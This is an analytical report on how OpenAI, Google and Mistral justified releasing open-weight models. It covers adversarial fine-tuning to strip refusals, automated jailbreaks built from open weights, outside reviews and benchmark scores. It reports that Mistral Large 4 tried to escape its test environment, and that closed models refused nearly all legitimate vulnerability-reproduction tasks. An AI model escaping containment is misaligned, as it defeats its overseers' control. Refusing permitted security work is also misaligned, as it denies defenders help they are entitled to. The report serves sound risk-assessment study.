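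The comparison with a fixed threshold is the most fragile part of the evidence, because the model would look safer than it is if the researchers failed to bring out all of its abilities. They listed several reasons this could have happened, including small training sets, simple tools, and the possibility that an attacker could put back the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out. The comparison with open models is the weaker argument for release, but its design is more cautious. The rival models received no training to bring out their abilities, so the comparison could make gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to them than it is.

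The "High" threshold in biology concerns how much a model helps novices, but Wallace and colleagues measured how well models answer questions alone, sometimes with a browser. Meta had at least run uplift studies with people for Llama 3, though those studies had limits. It is reasonable to infer from a poor score that a model would help novices little, since a model that cannot debug a procedure is unlikely to help a beginner debug one. But a good score would not prove that beginners could use the model's help.

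None of the three findings concerns the benefits. OpenAI described those in its announcement as reasons why open models matter. It said that the test results had informed the decision, but not how much benefit would justify how much risk. Its implied argument is that if a release adds very little risk, almost any real benefit is enough. This form of argument is sound and does not require putting a number on scientific progress or privacy, but it works only while the added risk is close to zero.

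Weighing benefits against risks also requires measuring both from the same baseline. OpenAI argued that gpt-oss added little danger because Qwen, Kimi and R1 were already available, but people could already adapt those models, run them privately and build businesses on them too. The benefits gpt-oss added were mostly strong reasoning at a size that fits on one processor, along with an American developer and an unusually open chain of thought. R1 and Kimi K2 are several times larger and need far more hardware. But a model that is cheap for a small clinic to run is also cheap for a criminal to run and retrain. Wallace and colleagues listed ease of running and fine-tuning among the factors their estimate of marginal risk left out, so OpenAI counted low cost only as a benefit.

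The researchers warned against relying on marginal risk alone because small increases can add up, which supports keeping the fixed threshold as the main test. In the ICLR 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, they end the abstract by saying that the results led them to believe the "net new harm" was limited, whereas they previously ended it by saying that the results contributed to the decision to release. They use "net" to mean marginal and did not subtract any benefits.

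### METR's review

OpenAI gave three outside reviewers an early look at the method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates dangerous abilities in AI systems. Its announcement cited their review as a sign of rigour. METR's own account, published in October 2025, is more limited than the announcement might suggest.

METR reviewed how OpenAI had tested the model, not the model's overall abilities or the merits of releasing the weights. OpenAI had told reviewers that a recommendation was in scope if it concerned catastrophic risk, would improve the tests, and could be carried out within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. The draft and transcripts that METR first received described malicious fine-tuning of o4-mini, not gpt-oss. METR also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that let OpenAI review and approve what it published.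 METR said that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions, but that OpenAI had asked it to remove a reference to differences between the draft of the study and the published version.

Within these limits METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. This is how OpenAI responded to the urgent ones:

| METR's urgent recommendation | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Check that ProtocolQA gives reliable results | Fixed a version that had overestimated performance and reran every model |
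| Train on biology data closer to ProtocolQA | Added procedures into which o3 had inserted deliberate errors |
| Show how scores change with more attempts or computing | Published charts |
| State what resources the imagined attacker has | Defined the attacker in the study |
| Separate refusals from lack of ability | Reported results for a version trained only to stop refusing |
| Give clear criteria for calling a model "High", and justify them | Explained why it used ProtocolQA, but published no criteria |

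Of the 17 recommendations, METR counted eight as implemented and one, on the criteria for "High", as partly addressed. OpenAI did best on the recommendations for drawing out the model's abilities, adopting five of seven, but adopted only two of the six that asked for additional tests. OpenAI reported 22 recommendations from all three reviewers and said it had acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers considered most urgent.

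The review led to a harder test of laboratory skill and better training data for the simulated attack, both of which made OpenAI less likely to miss a dangerous ability. But METR's main doubt was whether the test results showed that gpt-oss was below "High". When METR raised the issue again after publication, OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them, or how it had registered them. Outsiders can therefore check that gpt-oss scored below certain experts on certain tests, but not that this puts it below "High".

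On Tacit Knowledge, whether gpt-oss did better than experts depends on which of OpenAI's two expert scores is used. The scores are 80% for the answer that most experts gave and 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile, and every model OpenAI tested fell between them. For ProtocolQA, the study describes 54% as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while the model card describes the same figure as the experts' consensus and gives 42% as the median.

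METR noted that o3 had already scored above the expert baseline on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. One of the reviewers' urgent recommendations was to drop ProtocolQA from the thresholds because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying that the test gave a safety signal no other test did and that removing it would leave a major gap. Keeping it makes sense because someone who cannot fix a failed experiment will not make much progress with a pathogen. But OpenAI has not said whether a model must beat experts on every test to be labeled "High". If it must, each additional test makes the label harder to reach, including the new TroubleshootingBench, on which o3 also fell short.

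OpenAI turned down two other urgent suggestions. It declined to rerun all the tests with a setup that picks the best of many attempts, because it expected little gain. It also declined to test whether an attacker could use an open model to fill in the answers that a closed one refuses to give, because closed models rarely refused the harmless tasks in its tests. That accurately describes the tests, but it is an odd reason not to study a question about harmful tasks.

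### Attacks and harms outside the tests

METR noted that the study covers only attackers with the resources OpenAI described. If a biotechnology company with a larger budget heavily retrained gpt-oss for legitimate work and published the resulting weights, someone with very little money could start from those weights. METR understood this case to be outside the study's scope.

Tse and colleagues would also want the tests to cover a wider range of attacks. They argue that a developer should consider everything that people can do to a model's internal safeguards, including merging the model with others or editing it directly, whereas Wallace and colleagues relied mainly on one form of further training. The difference probably matters little for refusals, since the fine-tuning had already removed them. It could matter for abilities, because someone could combine gpt-oss with a model that has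 the knowledge it lacks. OpenAI argued in the model card that gpt-oss has limited use in laboratory work that depends on images because it reads only text, but an attacker could pair it with a model that reads images.

The worst-case tests also leave out ordinary harm, since OpenAI used malicious fine-tuning only to look for catastrophic risks. OpenAI did check how gpt-oss responds to requests involving harassment, extremism or fraud, but only in the released model, not an altered one. The tests don't measure how much a cheap model that doesn't refuse such requests would add to what scammers already have.

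OpenAI also held a public red-teaming contest to find problems with the models, with a $500,000 prize fund. It promised to publish the findings and a dataset based on them. The contest began after the weights were public, so it could help later developers but not change this release.

### What has happened since

In October 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss-safeguard, versions of the same two models that classify text according to a safety policy the user supplies. The company continued to sell its most capable models through its own services.

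Closed models have since moved far beyond o3. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that this later OpenAI model outscored every human expert on each of the non-profit's knowledge tests. It scored 68% on World-Class Biology, a set of questions that only a handful of specialists could answer and one of the four tests SecureBio had run on gpt-oss. This makes o3 a poor guide to today's frontier, but it doesn't invalidate OpenAI's comparison. Trailing o3 was reassuring in 2025 because OpenAI had judged o3 to be below "High". Less than three weeks before gpt-oss came out, OpenAI had begun to treat a newer product, ChatGPT agent, as "High" in biology. An open-weight model that trailed the best closed model of 2026 could therefore still be too dangerous to publish under the same rule. OpenAI still includes ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench in its biological tests for GPT-5.5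 Instant, so a future open release could face some of the same tests.

Developers have written this method into their rules more often than they have published results from it. Tse and colleagues call testing under hostile fine-tuning a necessary step before any open release. Meta also promised such tests, but when it announced Muse Spark Open, it did not say whether it had run them. Smaller developers may not be able to match OpenAI's effort. OpenAI used its best training system, datasets built by its own staff, three sets of reviewers, and experts with doctorates to set the baselines, yet it still lacked the resources to fine-tune the rival models.

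Wallace and colleagues expected their conclusion to hold only for a short time. If abilities kept growing at a similar pace, they wrote, even small open models might reach "High". Developers would then need ways to stop people from training a model towards certain tasks, and society would need stronger defences against biological and cyber threats. Without these, OpenAI's reasoning would lead it to keep such a model closed however useful it was, because its rule has no step for weighing benefits against risks.

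## Google's case for Gemma

Unlike OpenAI, Google has included benefits in its release rule from the start. On February 21, 2024, the day it published the weights of its first Gemma models, it said in *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024) that it releases a model only when it has determined that the "benefits are significant, and the risks of misuse are low or can be mitigated", and that it took the same approach to open models.

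Google's rule differs from a marginal-risk test because it doesn't compare a model's risk with a baseline. Suppose a model could give real help to a poisoner, and a rival has already published one that gives the same help. A marginal-risk test would allow the release because the new model adds almost no risk. Google's rule, read literally, would forbid it because the risk is not low and the developer can do little to reduce it once people have the weights. The rule also requires significant benefits, whereas OpenAI's reasoning required only some.

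In practice, Google defended Gemma with a marginal-risk argument.

### The first Gemma report

The first Gemma models had 2 billion and 7 billion parameters. In the technical report *Gemma* (2024), Google predicted that developers would use them to build applications in science, education and the arts, and that access would lower costs for new companies and independent developers. Google published each model both before and after the training that teaches it to follow instructions and behave safely, so that researchers could study what this training changes. Researchers need the weights for this because a hosted chatbot gives users only the finished version. Google did not estimate how large any of these benefits would be.

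Google also had commercial reasons for releasing Gemma. A Google DeepMind product director told Kahn (2024), in *Google unveils new family of open-source AI models called Gemma*, that developers often combined cheap open models with expensive closed ones. Google hoped that offering both would persuade them to build entire applications on its cloud platform.

Google listed deepfakes, disinformation and illegal material as risks of releasing Gemma. It admitted that it could not prevent people from fine-tuning the model for malicious purposes, although its terms of use forbade this. It also said that developers who used Gemma would not have the filters that a host uses to reduce toxic answers, false statements and leaks of personal information. It called the release irreversible, and acknowledged that the harms of open models were not yet well defined and that there was no established framework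 for evaluating them.

If Google could not prevent malicious fine-tuning, Gemma could satisfy the release rule only if its risks were low to begin with. Google argued that they were low because larger systems were already accessible, so Gemma would have "a negligible effect on the overall AI risk portfolio". It concluded that "the benefit of Gemma to the AI community outweighs the risks described". This conclusion mentions only the AI community, which would receive most of the benefits Google had listed, but deepfakes and disinformation would also harm people outside it.

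Kahn raised a risk that Google did not list. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had shown that an attacker with an open model's weights could automatically design prompts that also got past the guardrails of most closed models. Kahn suggested that Gemma might make such attacks on Gemini easier because the two shared research and technology, which Google presented only as an advantage.

Google's published tests of Gemma had little to do with deliberate misuse. Google checked whether the model would repeat its training data, and found no case in which it reproduced the most sensitive kind of personal information. It also asked human raters to compare Gemma's answers for safety with those of Mistral 7B, an open model of similar size. The raters preferred the answers of an updated version of the larger Gemma 51.5% of the time and Mistral's 24.6%. Both tests concerned accidental harm from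 the model as Google released it.

Google said in its post that it had also tested Gemma's ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, to hack and to copy itself. It did not publish those results in the technical report, though it told NTIA a month later that tests after hostile fine-tuning had found nothing of concern. Google also did not show how Gemma compared on these dangers with the larger systems that its argument relied on. It could not include Llama 2 in its published safety tests because Meta's licence was too restrictive. Such licence terms make it harder for others to measure marginal risk.

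### How the argument changed from Gemma 2 to Gemma 4

Google repeated the "negligible effect" argument for the next two generations of Gemma. *Gemma 2* (2024) and the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) compared the new models with larger *open* models, whereas the first report had referred more loosely to larger systems. Comparing them with open models is fairer, since hosted systems have safeguards that downloaded ones lack.

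| Release | Largest model | Dangerous-capability results in the technical report | Argument about added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, February 2024 | 7 billion parameters | None | Larger systems are already accessible |
| Gemma 2, June 2024 | 27 billion | Low CBRN knowledge; hacking challenges | Larger, more powerful open models exist |
| Gemma 3, March 2025 | 27 billion | Low CBRN knowledge | Larger, powerful open models exist |
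| Gemma 4, April 2026 | 31 billion | None | Not repeated |

Gemma 2 had the fullest set of published tests. Google reported that the model knew little about CBRN weapons. In capture-the-flag hacking challenges, it did better than CodeGemma, an earlier Gemma model for programming, but worse than the closed Gemini 1.5 Pro. These results support the claim that Gemma 2 was not dangerous more strongly than the claim that it added nothing to what open models could already do, since the comparison was with Google's own models.

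Google also had better evidence of benefits by then. In July 2024, *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced two sets of tools built on Gemma 2. ShieldGemma is a group of classifiers that screen a model's inputs and outputs for hate speech, harassment, sexual content and dangerous content. Gemma Scope uses sparse autoencoders, small networks that separate a model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. Outsiders can use it to study a model they can run themselves, which makes it one of the more concrete safety benefits any developer has offered. ShieldGemma, like Meta's Llama Guard, is optional, so it helps careful developers but does not restrain malicious users.

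For Gemma 3, Google described its testing as proportionate to risk, a principle it had stated in the first report. It also reworded its 2024 release rule, saying it would share models only when confident that the benefits "significantly outweigh foreseeable risks", and it repeated this wording for Gemma 4. The new wording is looser than the 2024 rule in one respect, although it sounds stricter. It could allow the release of a model with serious risks that nobody could mitigate if the benefits were great enough, which the 2024 rule would not allow however useful the model was.

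The *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) contains no results from CBRN or hacking tests. Google wrote that the models had undergone "the same rigorous safety evaluations as Gemini models" and mentioned "targeted safety testing" that upheld its Frontier Safety Framework. Google tested the models without safety filters, which is the right choice for an open model. It reported minimal violations of its content policies and major improvements over earlier Gemma models, but gave no figures. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B*, lists the same content categories: child sexual abuse material, dangerous content such as encouragement of suicide, sexually explicit material, hate speech and harassment. Neither document mentions tests after hostile fine-tuning.

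In 2024 Google said it held Gemma to a higher standard than its closed models because it had fewer ways to limit misuse after release. In 2026 it said only that Gemma went through the same evaluations as those models. By then it had also replaced its own terms of use, which forbade harmful uses, with the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such restriction. The new licence probably makes little difference to a determined attacker, but Google's reason for the higher standard still applies.

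Google did not visibly test more as its models became more capable. Gemma 4's largest model scored 84.3% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 42.4% for Gemma 3. Its rating on Codeforces problems, which measure competitive programming, rose from 110 to 2,150. Part of the gain comes from a new mode in which the model reasons before answering. Science knowledge and coding are not the same as weapons knowledge and hacking, but they are related closely enough that Gemma 3's low CBRN result and Gemma 2's hacking scores are weak evidence of what Gemma 4 can do. Google may have run new tests privately, and those results would be the evidence readers most need.

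Google has published such evidence for closed models. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes how experts assessed the model's answers to open-ended questions about biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and says that outside testers also examined these risks. It concludes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached Google's critical level for CBRN, but reports finding that the model's accurate, detailed answers could lower barriers for attackers with few resources at several stages of certain attacks. Google DeepMind later published a separate report on Gemini 3 Pro's results under the Framework. Google built Gemma 4 from the research behind Gemini 3 and made it available to download, but less information is public about its dangers than about those of the closed model.

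### Small models and the closed lead

Google's case rests on three facts about Gemma: the models are small, larger open models exist, and Google's best models stay closed.

A model's small size is weaker protection against misuse than it was. The Gemma 4 report includes a ranking from Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and choose the better one. On June 19, 2026, the 31-billion-parameter Gemma scored 1451, about level with Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, which has a trillion parameters. Z.AI's GLM 5.1, the highest-ranked open model, has 24 times as many parameters as Gemma but led it by only 24 points. Under Arena's Elo scoring, people would be expected to prefer GLM's answers about 53% of the time. Arena measures which answers people like, not how much a model could help an attacker, and a larger model may still know much more about pathogens. But if Google advertises that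 Gemma rivals much larger models, it can't also treat Gemma's size as evidence that it is weak.

The argument from larger open models still holds, but more narrowly. Seven open models in the table, all from Chinese developers, ranked above Gemma 4, so Google did not release the most capable open model. But it did make nearly the same general ability much easier to run. A compressed version of the 31-billion-parameter model needs about 19 GB of memory, so it can run on a good home computer. As with gpt-oss, comparing it with models that few people can run at home overlooks this difference.

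The argument also makes Google's decision depend on what its competitors release. This makes it more likely that small increases in risk will add up, a problem Google itself described to NTIA.

Keeping Gemini ahead of Gemma has commercial value because customers must pay for Gemini. It could also make Gemma safer, because Google can monitor and study how people misuse a hosted Gemini model before it gives similar abilities to an open one. This would resemble the trial period Google suggested to NTIA for the most capable open models. The safety benefit depends on Google using what it learns from the closed model to make decisions about the open one, and on telling readers how it did so. Otherwise, Gemma will get the same abilities later without the added safety.

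Google's argument for releasing Gemma would probably not justify releasing a model as capable as its best Gemini. There would be no larger open model to make the effect of the release negligible, so Google would have to show that the risks were low in themselves. Its published Gemma tests have never been thorough enough to show that. The benefits might also be much larger, but Google has not said how it would measure them.

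### What the Frontier Safety Framework would allow

The current version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 15 days after Gemma 4's release, gives some idea of how Google would handle that case. It defines "critical capability levels", beyond which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. For CBRN weapons, a model reaches this level if the help it gives people with low to medium resources would cause additional expected harm on a severe scale, compared with a world without generative AI. The new version adds a lower "tracked" level for significant but less severe harm. If a model reaches neither level, Google treats it as acceptable to release, without weighing its benefits.

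If a model does reach one of the misuse levels, Google considers two sets of protections:

1. Safeguards in use, such as refusal training, monitoring and account bans, must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. Google may take into account that other public models are just as capable and have weaker safeguards.
2. Security for the weights must meet a recommended level or otherwise be adequate. Google may accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of an open release outweigh the risks.

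Google could therefore, in principle, publish the weights of a model above its own critical level. Meta's 2025 framework forbade release of a high-risk model whatever its benefits, and OpenAI's reasoning for gpt-oss suggested a similar limit. Google would still have to satisfy the first condition, which is difficult because it cannot monitor or ban people who run the weights themselves. It would probably have to argue that other developers had already published something equally dangerous. Under the Framework, Google measures danger against a world without generative AI but can then excuse that danger by comparison with rivals' models. The Framework contains no method for deciding when benefits outweigh risks, and Google acknowledges that its assessments will often be partly subjective.

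It is unclear how much of this applies to Gemma. Google requires a full assessment before the first external release of a new frontier model. For models behind the frontier, it says only that it "may" check whether their abilities have changed enough to require one. The Gemma 4 report cites the Framework but does not specify which level of scrutiny the models received.

### What Google could withdraw

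In October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn (2025), a Tennessee Republican, wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to complain about Gemma, which Google had already released. When asked whether anyone had accused her of rape, the model had invented an accusation by a state trooper, placed it in a 1987 election campaign that never happened, and supplied links to news articles that did not exist. Blackburn asked Google to explain the failure, remove the defamatory material from Gemma and prevent similar output. She also told the company to shut the model down "until you can control it."

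The next day Google announced it was removing Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, "to prevent confusion". VentureBeat reported that developers could still use the model through an API. Google said it had never intended Gemma as a consumer tool, according to eWeek's *Google Pulls Gemma AI After Defamation Claim* (2025).

In a second letter, published by her office in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (2025), Blackburn objected that closing one website had not contained the model, because developers had already put the same weights into hundreds of applications. She was right. Google could stop hosting Gemma and train a better version, but it could not remove the false story from existing copies or obey her demand to shut the model down.

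Her other argument is less certain. Because Gemini did not invent accusations when asked the same question, she concluded that Google could have prevented the harm in Gemma. But Gemini is more capable and Google can filter its answers, so the comparison does not show that Google could have trained Gemma to do as well. It illustrates what users lose without those protections, a loss Google had conceded in the first Gemma report. She also accused Google's models of bias against conservatives, but establishing that would take far more than a few examples.

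The "negligible effect" argument is weak for this kind of harm. Other open models also invent facts, so Gemma may have added little to the total, but that does not help a person it falsely accuses. Five months later, Google had trained Gemma 4 to hedge or refuse more often when it might be wrong, but the company still did not list false claims about real people among the content categories it tested.

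### Outside assessments

Outsiders have had little to assess. In the Gemma 4 report, Google credits only internal safety teams, although it had used outside testers for Gemini 2.5. OpenAI had also brought in outside reviewers for gpt-oss.

In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab (AIAL) at Trinity College Dublin graded Google's public summary of Gemma 4's training content. In AIAL's *Gemma 4* (2026), the document itself received 88.9 out of 100 for transparency and 65.8 for usefulness, while its general information section received 72.5 and 54.6. These are respectable marks for disclosing what went into the model, but they do not cover its dangerous abilities, for which Google has published no results that an outsider could grade.

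## Mistral's case for open weights

Google kept its best models closed and published smaller ones. Mistral, which Arthur Mensch, Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix founded in Paris in April 2023, set out to close the gap between open and closed models. In September 2023 it published the weights of its first model, the 7-billion-parameter Mistral 7B, under the Apache 2.0 license. The accompanying post, *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023), gave reasons for openness in general but no rule like Google's for deciding when to publish a model.

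### The argument of September 2023

Mistral's first reason was competition. It wanted to build "a credible alternative to the emerging AI oligopoly", and predicted that open models would overtake proprietary ones for most uses, as Linux had done among operating systems, a comparison Zuckerberg also made ten months later. Selling cheap access to a closed model would also create competition for the large firms, but publishing weights goes further because customers can leave Mistral too and keep the model.

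The second reason was customer control. A business that runs a model on its own machines keeps its data private and can shrink or adapt the model to suit the task. These benefits are the best-supported part of the case, as they were for Llama. Mistral also promised that customers could "customise the guardrails and the editorial tone", which a closed provider would decide for them. Mistral counted this freedom only as a benefit, but it would be useful to a fraudster who wants a model that never refuses as well as to a newspaper that finds a chatbot too timid about politics.

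Mistral also argued that openness improves safety. It said public institutions and private companies could audit open models for flaws and detect misuse, and it called open models its strongest bet for detecting misinformation. Open models might help people build better misinformation detectors, but they also help others write misinformation, and the post gave no evidence about which effect would be larger.

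Mistral has also limited outside scrutiny by withholding the training data for Large 3, which it published in December 2025. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, accused Mistral of "open-washing" and said the omission made true performance evaluation impossible. That is too strong, since anyone with the hardware can run and test the model. But without the data, outsiders can't easily check whether the model was trained on the test questions.

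### Mistral 7B, Mixtral and the search-engine argument

The September post described no safety tests. Within days, the news site 404 Media reported that the chat version of Mistral 7B would give instructions for murder and discuss the merits of ethnic cleansing. Paul Röttger, a language model safety researcher, criticised the company for releasing it without discussing safety. Mistral added a note saying that the chat version was a quick demonstration with no moderation mechanism, and that the company wanted to work with the community on guardrails. Releasing it this way fitted Mistral's view that customers were responsible for guardrails, but it left the first users without any.

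In a paper the following month, Mistral's researchers reported that the model refused all 175 unsafe requests in a test when given a recommended system prompt, a standing instruction that an operator places before the user's request. This helps a company that wants a polite chatbot, but it doesn't restrain anyone else, because whoever runs the model can delete the instruction.

Mistral released its next model, Mixtral, in December 2023 by posting a download link on social media, and explained it a few days later. The company reported tests of truthfulness and bias, and candidly warned that without an instruction to refuse, the model would do whatever it was told. But the tests and the warning gave little information about how much the model could help someone who meant to cause serious harm.

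Mensch argued that current models add little to what people can find with a search engine. This is a marginal-risk argument with web search as the baseline. It was plausible for small models in 2023, and Meta's uplift studies in 2024 gave it some support. The argument is much weaker for models that can do technical work themselves. Mistral now advertises that its newest model can reproduce a software flaw in a working program, while a search engine can find a description of the flaw but can't reproduce it.

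### The dispute over the AI Act

In 2023 EU negotiators had to decide whether the AI Act should regulate general-purpose models or only the products that companies build with them. Mensch wanted it to regulate only the products. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of general-purpose models follow codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Critics suspected that Mistral had influenced the proposal, partly because Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising the company and held shares in it.

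The criticism grew in February 2024, when Mistral launched Mistral Large without publishing its weights and announced a partnership with Microsoft. Some members of the European Parliament complained that Mistral had argued to lawmakers for European independence and was now working with a large American company.

Mensch's argument for regulating products has the same gap as Google's proposal to put liability near the end use, since it does little about a criminal who alters a model at home. Mistral's commercial interest doesn't make his argument wrong, but it does help explain the company's later choices about openness. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Mistral AI*, the company has published models under Apache 2.0, research and non-production licences, and a modified MIT licence, and sells others only as a service. Mistral never promised to open everything, and its first post announced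 a commercial offering alongside the open models. But a policy that varies this much can't rest only on the principle that AI should be open.

### Independence from American suppliers

In December 2023 Mensch said he wanted to create "a European champion with a global vocation", according to Contrary Research's *Mistral AI*. By 2026 independence had become central to the company's case. WIRED reported Mensch's argument that running open-weight models on domestic infrastructure is one of the few ways European businesses can guarantee uninterrupted access to AI.

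This claim has better evidence than most developers can offer for any benefit. In June 2026 the United States temporarily restricted distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, according to the Russian-language report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026). CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, wrote that the shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 showed that the US could end access overnight without Europe having a say. A company running a model on its own servers would have kept its access.

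But it would have done so with any downloaded model, including a Chinese one. Mistral itself began offering Z.AI's GLM-5.3 to customers in August. Mistral differs in being a European developer that trained its latest model from scratch in its own European data centres. That matters to customers who distrust Chinese models or can't use them, but it is a narrower benefit than independence. Mistral also trained the model on 3,800 Nvidia processors, so it still depends on American chips. American companies made a similar argument for their own country in the July 2026 letter.

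### Large 4 as a tool for defenders

On October 6, 2026, Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, of which about 50 billion are active at a time. It offered access through an API and promised to release the weights by the end of the month. Its justification was more specific than the one it gave in 2023. Mistral argued that security teams often need to reproduce a flaw to prove it is real, and that closed models may refuse to help. Because attackers can jailbreak those models, it said, defenders need equally capable ones that won't refuse. It added that defenders need to know that nobody will cut off their access during an incident.

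The Tom's Hardware article *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* published scores from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis that support part of this. CyberGym-E2E tests whether a model can find, reproduce and patch real flaws in open-source software. The firm's Cyber Index averages a model's score on this test with its scores on two others.

| Model | Weights | CWE-Bench | DeepsecBench | CyberGym-E2E | Cyber Index |
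|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 4 preview | Promised | 51% | 16% | 82% | 50 |
| Xiaomi MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Open | 63% | 26% | 79% | 56 |
| Z.AI GLM-5.3-Flash | Open | 56% | 20% | 74% | 50 |
| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 63% | 37% | 0% | 33 |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 58% | 27% | 1% | 29 |

The two closed models scored near zero on CyberGym-E2E because they refused the tasks. Both beat Large 4 on the other two tests, although they declined some tasks. Large 4's advantage was therefore mostly that it refused less. This helps security teams, but it also helps attackers, who need to find and reproduce flaws too and can skip the patching.

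Two Chinese open-weight models already matched or beat the preview on the index. Compared with those models, Large 4 adds little danger, but it also offers defenders little benefit beyond a European supplier. Mistral trained the model for three more weeks and reported, when it published the weights, that the released version scored 51 on the index, still behind MiMo and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash.

### What Mistral tested and conceded

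Before publishing the weights, Mistral gave cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities a version with reduced moderation and expanded hacking abilities. This was a marked improvement on 2023 and a better test for an open release than counting refusals.

Mistral nevertheless advertised a refusal rate. The released model refused, on average, 96.6% of the hacking requests in three public sets of harmful prompts, compared with 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3, 84% for Google's Gemma 4 and 51% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Mistral ran the comparison itself and tested each model as released. The figure is useful to a company that wants a model that won't readily help its staff attack others, but it is little help in judging the risk from a hostile group with the weights, which could train the refusals away.

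Mistral acknowledged that the model could make attacks on other people's systems easier. Cornelißen (2026), in *Mistral Large 4*, reported that the company had observed this since the preview. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* reported that Mistral had adjusted its safeguards in response, and Cornelißen added that it planned to tighten them further over the coming months. Only customers of Mistral's API will get those changes automatically. The company warned that anyone else hosting the model must supply their own guardrails.

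According to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*, Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Reuters that Large 4 had attempted to get outside the environment in which Mistral was testing it. He said that Mistral had expected this and had stopped it. Mistral's precautions may have been adequate, but they don't protect people who later connect the model to their own tools and networks, so Mistral had reason to tell them what the model had attempted and which controls had stopped it. Mensch dismissed American executives' warnings that AI could threaten humanity as self-serving. The warnings may help companies that sell closed models, but Mensch also has a commercial interest in dismissing them because Mistral sells open ones.

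### The release and its licence

Mistral published the weights on October 29, two days after the date Cybernews had reported but within the deadline Mistral had set itself. "I'm not comfortable living in a world in which open weights do not exist," Stock said, according to CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. He added that once a model is out, "it's impossible to contain access", which protects users from being cut off but also means that anyone can use it. He described this trade-off accurately, but his preference for a world with open weights doesn't settle whether Mistral should have released this model, since many other open-weight models already exist.

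Mistral released the weights with a model card and said a detailed technical report would follow. As with Meta's Muse Spark Open, people could download the model before they could read the developer's full account of it.

Mistral released Large 3 under Apache 2.0. Large 4 has a new licence, the Mistral Ecosystem Open-Weight License, which lets people use, alter, retrain and share the model, including commercially. However, companies that sell access to models through an API or a hosted service need a separate licence from Mistral for any commercial use. Cornelißen noted that this restriction affects European cloud providers as well as American ones, and that it is unclear whether it covers products that let customers prompt the model freely.

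The restriction weakens the independence argument for smaller organisations. The standard version of Large 4 needs eight high-end Nvidia processors, and the compressed version needs four. A hospital or town council without that hardware would have to rent the model from Mistral or from a host that Mistral has licensed. Large companies and governments can run it themselves and gain most of the promised control. The hardware requirement also prevents most lone criminals from running the model, though a well-funded group still could.

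### What European law now requires

The AI Act now covers models as well as products. CSET explains that developers of general-purpose models must meet transparency duties and comply with copyright law, and that if their models pose systemic risk, they must also assess and reduce it. The law presumes such risk when training uses more than 10^25 computing operations. Even if Large 4 poses no systemic risk, it might not qualify for the open-source exemption from some transparency duties, because its licence restricts hosting.

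Mistral does not state in its documents which category Large 4 belongs to, according to News.at. A rough calculation suggests that the model could easily pass the threshold of 10^25 operations. If each of the 3,800 processors performed 10^15 useful operations a second, together they would perform 3.8 × 10^18 a second and reach 10^25 in about 30 days. Mistral has not published the length of the run, so this shows only that an ordinary training run of a month or two would be enough.

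A voluntary code of practice sets out one way to comply with the Act. Its safety chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, commits signatories to a safety and security framework. Mistral signed the code in 2025, although that summer Mensch joined other European executives in asking the EU to pause parts of the Act for two years. Red Hot Cyber noted that Mistral's website also has technical documentation for its Mistral 3 models and material on governance and risk. If Large 4 has systemic risk, the most useful document for judging its release would be an assessment of what attackers could do with it after removing its safeguards.

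CEPS doubts that the EU could enforce these duties effectively against a file that anyone can copy. It wants the AI Office, which oversees the rules, to test models' hacking abilities itself instead of relying on developers' reports. Open weights make that easier, which is the best support for Mistral's old claim about public scrutiny. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, spent weeks asking for access to Anthropic's closed Mythos model, whereas it can download Large 4. But by the time ENISA can download a model, everyone else can too. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* proposes steering public procurement towards European open-weight developers while allowing openness only in proportion to demonstrated safety. That rule would have required Mistral to publish its safety evidence before releasing the weights.

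## How DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi releases are justified

American developers have often defended a release by pointing to Chinese models that people could already download. OpenAI compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek's R1, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3. Google's old argument, that larger open models already exist, now depends mostly on Chinese models. The Chinese developers' reasons therefore matter beyond their own releases. If nobody weighed the risks of R1 or Kimi K2, a later developer who uses them as a baseline is relying on a decision that was never justified.

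### What Liang Wenfeng said in 2024

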